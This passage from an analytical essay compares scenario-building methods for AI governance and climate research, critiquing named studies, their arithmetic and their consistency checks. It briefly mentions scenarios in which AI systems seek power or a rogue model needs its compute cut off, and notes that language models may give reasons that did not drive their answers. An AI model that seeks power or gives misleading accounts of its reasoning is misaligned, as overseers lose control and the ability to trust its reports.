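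The second rule depends on the meaning of a "narrow" American lead, which the Centre for Future Generations defines in two ways. In its list of variables, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but in its explanation of the rule, the lead is at least a year. Only the first definition justifies the exclusion, because an American company that is a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor, including those in China. An agreement removes the contradiction because the front-runner could then be an international consortium.

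Even the first definition has a gap. If a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead is negative and therefore less than a year, so a world can have both a front-runner and a "narrow" lead. Read literally, the rule removes every world in which China is clearly ahead and there is no agreement. Limiting "narrow" to cases in which the Americans lead would not help much, because a large Chinese lead would then share a value with a large American one. The variable needs a third value for worlds in which China leads.

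### Could governments race before AI research is automated?

The fourth rule matters most for governance. The researchers argued that AI would probably not become a national security priority on that scale without the exponential gains from automated research. This is a tendency at most, and exceptions are easy to imagine.

Governments act on what they expect a technology to do. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, three years before the first test showed that an atomic bomb would work, partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. Two governments could likewise each spend tens of billions of dollars trying to automate AI research before the other, and both could fail.

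The Centre's own arms-race scenario comes close to the excluded pair, a race without automated research. In the scenario, a state-backed training run in 2027 produces a leap in automation, so the state is involved before the leap. If the run's results had been disappointing, the two powers could have been left in a race without automated research.

"Open Frontier", one of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, offers weaker support. In it, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, while the world splits into American and Chinese spheres and a conflict in East Asia limits the supply of chips. It is an imperfect counterexample because partly automated research could still be three times as fast, and high tension is not the same as two national projects. But the British experts evidently did not think AI research had to be fully automated before relations turned hostile.

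Dropping the rule would restore 42 combinations, bringing the total to 252. The restored combinations would include worlds in which two governments have staked their prestige on AI and received much less than they paid for. A planner might want to know whether such governments would wind down the race or spend even more.

### Back to two variables

After this work with nine variables, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its five scenarios using only two: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several dominate development. These variables give only four combinations, so at least two of the scenarios must share one.

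Neither of the two headline variables concerns governance, even though two of the scenarios are called "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race". Those scenarios have the same projections for automated research until 2027, so readers have to look beyond the headline variables to learn why the two scenarios diverge. The Centre for Future Generations does point readers to the fuller framework, though, and two variables are easier to take in than nine.

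### A survey in place of consistency judgements

Kilian and colleagues tried to use morphological analysis on a scale too large for a workshop. Their table had 14 variables, each with three or four values. They recruited respondents from AI companies, universities, risk organisations and online forums. They received 79 surveys about how likely each value was and 42 about how much impact it would have.

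The respondents rated each value on its own, with instructions to leave interactions for later, and were not required to say whether two values could coexist. The researchers then paired the values and averaged their ratings. General AI, for instance, had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive "takeoff" had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. The researchers called the step that produced these pairs a cross-consistency assessment, but their example of an inconsistent pair was a variable matched with itself.

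Averaging the likelihoods of individual conditions cannot show whether the conditions conflict. An arms race had a likelihood of 0.67, international cooperation 0.37, and strong international governance 0.43. Strong governance during an arms race therefore scores 0.55, while strong governance in a cooperative world scores only 0.40. The pair that fits together less well gets the higher score because respondents thought an arms race was more likely than cooperation.

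The pairing also did not visibly reduce the number of possibilities. The researchers reported 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but the values they listed can form only 981 distinct pairs from different variables, so the 1,120 must include repeats.

They also calculated correlations between the ratings and read them as signs that one development could influence another. Race dynamics and the type of developer, for example, had a correlation of 0.993. But these correlations are between survey answers, so if some respondents rate everything high and others rate everything low, almost any two variables will appear correlated.

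A clustering program then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, from low to high, which became four scenarios. The mildest has slow progress and inward-looking countries. The most severe combines sudden progress, an arms race and AI systems that seek power. One of the middle two is more mixed, with fairly good safety standards despite competing blocs and powerful monopolies. A separate network analysis found two communities of values, one with an arms race, weak governance and falling safety standards, and the other with cooperation, strong governance and ideal standards. The process began with more than 15 million combinations and ended with something very like a merged axis, which is unsurprising when people rate each value by how dangerous it is and a program then groups similar ratings.

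The variables were also partly merged. International governance had its own column, but "race dynamics" offered a choice between cooperation, isolation, corporate monopoly and an arms race. Anyone describing a world with both an arms race and a corporate monopoly therefore has to leave one out.

The study is still useful as a record of researchers' views in 2022, when respondents thought advanced general AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. As a test of morphological analysis, it shows that building a large table adds little if nobody judges whether each pair of values can occur together.

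### Keeping every combination

Mengesha and colleagues instead wanted to find out which powers and skills governments would need in an AI crisis, such as the ability to cut off a rogue model's computing power. They worried that a hand-picked list of crises would be lopsided. Of the 15 planning scenarios that the American emergency agency FEMA used, 12 were about terrorism, so the list of capabilities drawn from them leaned towards terrorism.

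They chose four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they named three yes/no axes in advance and looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The axes for biological threats are whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the AI, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. If several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the most severe.

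They did not exclude any combination as implausible, which was practical with only eight combinations per threat. This has an advantage over voting, because even an unpopular combination needs a scenario. Participants in a bioterrorism workshop might never think of an unauthorised user who causes an outbreak by accident, but one of the eight combinations covers that case. Four threats should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so at least three combinations seem to have no scenario.

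Early results give some support to this approach. The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much between scenarios of the same threat as between different threats, so using one scenario per threat would have missed much of this variation. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

None of the three governance variables is an axis. The ratings assume a generically competent government, which fixes domestic capacity at a fairly high level. Coordination appears as a government capability, "international joint action", and ranks near the top under most of the decision rules. But the rule for "no-regret" capabilities covers only whether an action would be needed, effective and not too harmful. A separate rating covers whether a government could carry it out in time. In a world of open confrontation, a crisis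 might require joint action with the rival that governments could not achieve.

The researchers already have most of what they need to address this. They checked their scenarios against the five British worlds of 2026 and found that each scenario fits at least two of the worlds. They could rate joint action separately in each world to see whether it still ranks near the top both in "Take-Off", which has an arms race, and in "Augmented Growth", where allies share standards.

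### Influences without scores

None of the four projects used cross-impact balance analysis. The 2026 British report comes closest, because an annex describes in words how each uncertainty tends to move with the others. Six variables have only 30 possible one-way influences between pairs, so an analyst could turn much of the annex into a score matrix in a few days.

The first step would be to separate causes from effects. For example, the annex links low security with high capability because safety measures usually lag behind new capabilities. That describes how capability affects security, but it doesn't provide a score for the reverse effect.

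The signs of some effects would also be disputed. The Government Office for Science expects highly capable AI to feed an arms race but adds that it could mobilise cooperation instead. Poor security could do the same. An analyst would have to try both signs, as with the contested effect of rivalry on capacity, and see which scenarios depend on the choice. "Transformation Economy" would be worth testing because it combines fairly secure AI with the lowest cooperation score, while according to the annex no country can guarantee security alone.

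### What it would cost to add domestic capacity

None of the four projects gave domestic capacity its own variable, though adding one would take little work. The Centre for Future Generations could add a tenth yes/no variable to its nine-variable box for whether the American and Chinese governments can both stop their own developers from releasing a dangerous model. The researchers would then have to judge 36 more pairs of values, in addition to the original 144.

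The 210 surviving combinations would double to 420. Of these, 240 would include the multilateral agreement, and 120 of those 240 would have governments that cannot control their developers. If an agreement counts only when governments carry it out, those 120 are contradictory and 300 combinations remain. If signing is enough, all 420 remain.

The stories already rely on this variable. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the ten endings in the Centre for Future Generations' set, criminals use open-weight models for a wave of cyberattacks and relations between the major powers worsen. The United States, the EU and China then hastily pass matching laws against publishing the weights of very large models. This is a mixed world with tense relations, no treaty, and governments that all regulate their own developers. Whether those laws would work depends on whether the developers obey them, which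 the nine variables do not specify.

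## Do these methods produce better scenarios than two axes do?

One method's scenarios could be better than another's in several ways. They might contain fewer contradictions, leave out fewer important futures, or rest on reasoning that outsiders can follow more easily. A second team using the same method might be more likely to produce similar scenarios. The scenarios might also help readers make better decisions, or include one that resembles what later happens.

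A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. The most useful comparisons come from climate and energy research and test cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which keeps combinations whose values support each other. Several of the researchers also develop or recommend CIB, so exactly what they measured matters.

### The IPCC's four storylines

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published emissions scenarios based on four storylines. These formed, in effect, a two-by-two matrix of whether the world puts economic growth or the environment first and whether it becomes more global or more regional. Climate modellers relied on the scenarios for more than a decade.

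Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances (CIB) to check the consistency of the IPCC's four storylines. They broke each storyline into assumptions about individual variables and scored how the variables influence each other. They also ranked the other combinations of the same assumptions to see what the IPCC had left out. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set had too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

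Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes the doctoral research behind this in more detail. Some carbon-intensive futures, whose emissions might exceed any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed consistent when she changed the scores. One family of low-emission scenarios depended much more on the scores, becoming far more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy influenced energy systems more strongly.

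The finding about omitted futures is the more convincing of the two because it identifies a specific gap in a prominent set of scenarios, and changing the scores did not close it.

The finding about consistency is partly circular, because CIB tests the storylines against a rule that their writers had not tried to satisfy. A storyline can fail because its writers overlooked something, or because they would have scored an influence differently. The low-emission family may have failed for the second reason. Schweizer also interprets the less consistent scenarios as describing a transition rather than a lasting trend, and a planner might want to read about a transition.

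It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from CIB itself. In a second study, Schweizer estimated how high or low American electricity demand could be in 2050 by listing reasons for very high and very low demand. Widespread use of plug-in hybrid cars alone added about 40% to a simple projection of past trends, while better efficiency could avoid 40% of expected demand. Without a cross-impact matrix, she got a much wider range than the one in official projections. Examining assumptions one at a time may therefore reveal many futures that would otherwise be missed, even if the analyst doesn't use CIB.

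### Using CIB to fill a matrix

Researchers tried CIB on the next generation of climate scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, before the stories were final. The framework again had two axes: how hard it would be to cut emissions, and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. It specified five types of world. Both challenges were low in one, medium in another and high in a third, and only one challenge was high in each of the other two.

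The researchers invited 74 experts to choose the most important variables, and 25 replied in time. Their answers produced 13 variables, including population, income per person and the quality of governance. Each variable had three possible values, which gave 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. In another round, 19 experts supplied the 1,404 scores for the matrix. The researchers kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, about 0.06% of the total, and placed each one on the two axes by averaging the relevant variables.

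All five types of world contained consistent combinations. Of the 1,000, 850 were on the diagonal, where the two challenges rise and fall together, and 150 were in the mixed corners. A planner who merged the axes because they were correlated would have lost those 150. They include worlds where fast innovation makes emissions easier to cut, but bad governance leaves much of the world poor and ill-prepared for climate change.

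The 15% share counts every combination equally and depends on the decision to keep 1,000, so it is not a probability. It also depends on how the researchers defined the axes. They reported that the choice of variables and weights could strongly affect a combination's type, and that unequal weights could produce even more mixed worlds. They left coastal population out of the adaptation axis because it moved combinations towards the corner where everything is hard, which they considered an artefact.

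The researchers also found no good explanation for one of the mixed corners. Worlds where emissions are hard to cut but adaptation is easy tended to have high population growth and good governance, but these combinations had ended up there mainly because they did not fit elsewhere.

This study used CIB to check whether each box of a matrix could describe a consistent world, but did not compare CIB with a matrix. A team with a two-by-two on AI governance could run the same check. Energy researchers still use CIB to check scenarios. For example, *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, by Song, Zhang and Lu, applies it to scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality.

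### Does CIB find futures that discussion misses?

*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) reviewed what researchers had written about using CIB and collected seven promises and seven challenges from 13 reports.

| Promises | Challenges |
|---|---|
| More coherent stories | Takes a lot of time |
| A more complete set of futures | Has room for only a limited number of variables |
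| More transparent and repeatable | May exclude futures worth discussing |
| Less subjective | Still partly subjective |
| New insights into how society and technology interact | Cannot replace quantitative models, and struggles when a third factor changes an influence |
| A matrix that preserves the experts' knowledge | Needs experience and preparation |
| Easier work across disciplines | Needs other methods before and after it |

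Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite three case studies that compared CIB with intuitive logics, the discussion-based tradition behind the two-by-two matrix. In all three, including the test of the IPCC's storylines, CIB found futures that the discussions had missed.

A program that searches every combination will probably find new futures, so the important question is whether the extra futures matter. The carbon-intensive worlds clearly did. In other cases, the number of futures can make coverage seem broader than it is. Two of the energy studies in the review used scenario axes and had four storylines each. A CIB study of Germany's energy transition had 1,725 storylines, which its researchers used for statistical analysis, but they examined only four in detail. Readers of either kind of study get four detailed stories, though a reader of the CIB study can ask for one of the other 1,721.

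This benefit probably extends to morphological analysis, which also starts from every combination of values. The findings about consistency don't apply to it, because cross-consistency assessment tests only whether two values can coexist.

CIB can also help by removing futures. In a study of steel production costs in China and Germany up to 2030, simply combining the possible developments would have led to misleading conclusions, and CIB reduced the storylines to 13.

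However, searching for consistent scenarios does not guarantee varied ones. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) thought that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and more so when combined with techniques that ensure diverse scenarios.

### Can outsiders follow the reasoning?

Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats traceability as a substitute for taking part in the workshop. People who were not there need to see the assumptions, and how the team combined them, before they can decide whether to use the scenarios.

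One advantage of CIB is that a critic can trace every exclusion to particular scores and dispute them, whereas a matrix workshop may leave only a photograph of a whiteboard and the result of a vote.

In *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that CIB is more objective than intuitive logics. According to Weimer-Jehle and colleagues, Lloyd and Schweizer consider CIB more transparent, more reproducible and easier to revise.

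Lloyd and Schweizer also discuss a defence of intuitive logics that says objectivity is unsuitable for the future. There are no facts about 2040 yet, so in one sense nobody can be objective about it. But a procedure can still be objective in the sense that other people can inspect and repeat it. A climate assessment needs this because governments must trust it, while a company that wants its directors to question their own assumptions needs it less.

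Publishing the scores does not mean that readers will understand them. In the climate model with 13 variables, each sum adds 12 scores, and testing one combination in full requires 13 × 3 × 12 = 468 scores. In *The best of both worlds?*, Kosow (2016) found in two case studies that people must understand CIB before they can trace how the scenarios were made. In the second case, about Lima's water supply, one unintended effect was to disempower the scenario group and the computer modelers. By contrast, almost any minister can understand how two axes make four boxes, and can object to the axes without a specialist's help.

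### Would another team get the same answer?

The climate researchers had more than one expert's scores for many of the variables, so they could split the scores into two panels and repeat the analysis. In both panels' results, most of the consistent combinations fell on the diagonal, and the quality of governance separated worlds that could adapt easily from worlds that could not. But a high capacity for innovation went most clearly with lower barriers to cutting emissions in only one panel's results.

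This is encouraging, but the test was limited because both panels used the same variables, definitions and background material. Independent teams might have chosen different variables, which would probably change the results more than a few different scores would.

Small disagreements also add up when a method discards any combination that contains an excluded pair. Suppose two teams carry out a cross-consistency assessment of the same box. For each pair that the first team allows, there is an independent chance *d* that the second team excludes it. A combination of N values contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the second team keeps one of the first team's surviving combinations with probability

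(1 − d)^(N(N − 1)/2).

| Variables | Pairs in a combination | Kept if d = 2% | Kept if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 94% | 73% |
| 6 | 15 | 74% | 21% |
| 9 | 36 | 48% | 2% |

With six variables and a 10% chance of disagreement about each pair, the second team would discard about four out of five futures that the first had kept. Real disagreements would cluster around a few difficult questions, so the two teams would usually agree on more futures than this. Still, a planner with a large morphological box should have a second group judge at least some of the pairs.

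Two-by-two workshops have the same problem when teams choose their axes. A team that starts with 27 uncertainties, as the British Government Office for Science did, can choose from 351 pairs of axes. Two teams could easily agree about how the world works and still vote for different axes.

Agreement within a team can be misleading too. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues warn that a "consensus" score may reflect only a majority vote or who has power in the group. They suggest analysing the opposing views separately, which takes more time.

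These methods take considerable time, though perhaps less than the size of a matrix suggests. Experts in the climate workshop gave 108 scores in an hour or less, or about one every 33 seconds. At that pace, a complete set of 1,404 scores takes 13 hours of expert time. A governance model with six variables and three values each would need 270 scores, or two and a half hours. These estimates exclude the work of choosing and defining the variables and finding the experts, and each further opinion on a score adds to the total. Shortcuts can introduce several kinds of bias, as Kosow's case for Germany's environment agency showed.

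### Can AI models or crowds replace the experts?

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate an entire panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition, in fields such as policy, technology and public behaviour. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but to reach one answer on each question.

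The simulated panel chose 15 variables with three values each, which make about 14.3 million combinations and require 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations of 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. Each run varied the scores at random, by larger amounts where confidence was low, and added further shocks. Varying the scores is one answer to the complaint that CIB treats rough scores as exact.

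The results depend heavily on the confidence ratings, which came from the same model as the scores. A score with the highest confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one with the lowest has 1.5. Each sum adds 14 scores, so it would typically vary by about 0.7 points (0.2 × √14) if they all had the highest confidence, and by about 5.6 points, enough to overturn many results, if they all had the lowest. If the model's confidence ratings were too high, its scenarios would look more robust than they are.

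Ten simulated stakeholders, such as a trade union and an environmental group, then helped choose one path from the simulations. The chosen path reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, but this is not a finding about Germany because the instructions favoured paths that do so. In that path, policy stays at medium strength until 2045 and then tightens because of a random draw.

Ross and Ross call their standard of validation a "Glass Box". They kept the full transcripts of the simulated discussions so that anyone can check how the panel reached each decision. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, which would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Human experts working at the pace of the climate workshop could produce all 1,890 scores in about the same time.

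Readers can find bad arguments or misunderstood definitions in a transcript, but they can't tell from it whether real experts would have given similar scores. Ross and Ross did not compare their matrix with one from a human panel. The written argument also may not have produced the score, since language models can give reasons that had little influence on their answers. Ross and Ross acknowledge that a consistent combination may still make an incoherent story, that their model does not represent sudden breaks in how the system works, and that human experts could improve the results at every stage.

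The deeper problem is that five simulated experts are one model. Averaging several opinions helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n judges is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Correlation between errors | Error with 5 judges | Error with 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
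| 0 | 0.45σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.5 | 0.77σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 0.96σ | 0.95σ |

Adding more simulated experts achieves almost nothing if they share most of their errors. Ross and Ross mention giving each expert's role to a different AI model instead. That should help somewhat, although models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes.

Thompson (2026), in *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing*, collected scores for a CIB analysis through an online survey and posted the link on X. The survey asked people about their background and screened out non-experts. Thompson applied the method to the adoption of renewable energy and to AI in higher education.

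A survey like this can reach people who would never attend a workshop in Stuttgart or London, and nobody can dominate the discussion. But people who follow the same accounts may have read the same articles. On a subject like US–China rivalry, a hundred such respondents could be less informative than five people from different countries and professions. Averaging can also hide disagreement, because opposite scores cancel out.

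For AI governance, simulated experts seem most useful for writing a first draft and finding which scores matter. An analyst could have several models fill in the matrix, compare the signs of their scores, and ask human experts about the influences where the models disagree or where the score changes which combinations survive. The analyst should also give the experts a random sample of the other scores, to catch mistakes that all the models share.

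### Consistency, probability and false precision

A consistent combination can still be improbable. Suppose a scenario has 13 values, and each has an 80% chance of occurring given the ones before it. The chance that all 13 occur is 0.8¹³, or about 5%, though that scenario could still be the most likely of 1.6 million combinations.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding a fitting detail can make people rate a story as more likely, although an added detail can never make it more likely. People can make the same mistake with matrix scenarios, but a CIB scenario also comes with a number that looks like a measurement.

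Weimer-Jehle and colleagues take this danger seriously. They quote a description of CIB as processing data with "an air of rigour" and Kemp-Benedict's warning that its formal appearance masks the influence of the scorers' worldviews. Readers may therefore mistake the experts' shared beliefs for a result of the calculation.

Defenders of these methods can reply that worldviews shape a two-by-two matrix just as much, and that it gives critics no scores to examine. This is a good reply when someone does examine the scores, but most readers of a government report will see only the final scenarios. The scores make those scenarios seem more authoritative to readers who never check them. A team can reduce this problem by publishing results from at least two cross-consistency matrices filled in by people who disagree, and by leaving consistency scores out of the summary.

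### Does pruning remove the surprise that matters?

Planners write scenarios partly to prepare for surprises, which are often events that experts thought would not happen. A method that discards scenarios experts find inconsistent could therefore discard the most valuable ones. Kosow reports a related criticism from researchers of social transitions, who see inconsistencies as signs of change. On this view, slightly inconsistent scenarios deserve more attention than perfectly stable ones.

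The risk of wrongly excluding a pair grows with the number of exclusions. If a group has a 95% chance of being right about each exclusion, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n exclusions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 10% for the two exclusions in the governance box and 79% for 30. A large box therefore probably contains at least one wrongly excluded pair, although that pair may never occur.

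Later stages can remove surprises too. Before choosing a path, Ross and Ross screened out candidates with patterns they considered problematic, including "backsliding after improvement". In AI governance, such a filter would have removed paths that included the European Union's July 2026 decision to postpone parts of its AI Act.

A two-by-two matrix has the same problem. It omits every future outside its four quadrants, usually without listing them, whereas a pruned morphological box records what the group excluded and why. One advantage of the matrix is that its writers can put anything they like into a story. Kosow found little room for creativity in the German case, and in Lima, using CIB tended to narrow the choice of scenarios.

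Weimer-Jehle and colleagues suggest letting participants describe futures without regard to consistency, then using CIB to identify the obstacles to each. A workshop could do this with a treaty between the United States and China during intense rivalry. The scores would show which influences work against the treaty, and the group could discuss what might overcome them.

### Do the scenarios come true, and do they improve decisions?

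Schweizer wrote that her results had anticipated a real development, because global emissions were tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered. But the papers she cites for the emissions trend were published from 2006 to 2008, and she completed her doctorate in 2010, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

Later events also make the CIB analysis look less impressive. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s but only about 1% a year in the 2010s. This slowdown does not refute the analysis, because it identified a consistent future rather than a probable one, and the IPCC's scenarios run to 2100. But it does show that how well a set of scenarios seems to have done can depend heavily on the year it is checked.

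The seven promises in the review do not include better decisions. Psychology offers a hopeful precedent. Paul Meehl reported in 1954 that simple formulas usually predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians did, and CIB similarly uses arithmetic to combine people's small judgements. But Meehl could compare predictions with what happened to many patients, while a scenario team has only one future to check against, and CIB does not produce predictions.

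To test whether CIB leads to better decisions than a matrix, researchers would have to give many teams the same problem, randomly assign each team to one of the two methods, and test the plans against events the teams had not foreseen. None of the comparisons above does this, and it would be expensive. Suppose half of the matrix teams produce a plan that holds up and 65% of the CIB teams do, which would be a large improvement. Researchers would need about 170 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

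Checking the exclusions takes much less work. A team can publish a dated list of the pairs it judged impossible, with its reasons, and anyone can see later whether any of them have occurred. Climate researchers might have to wait decades to find out, but in AI governance an exclusion can fail within months. A list from March 2024 that ruled out any agreement between the United States and China during intense rivalry would have needed a correction by that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
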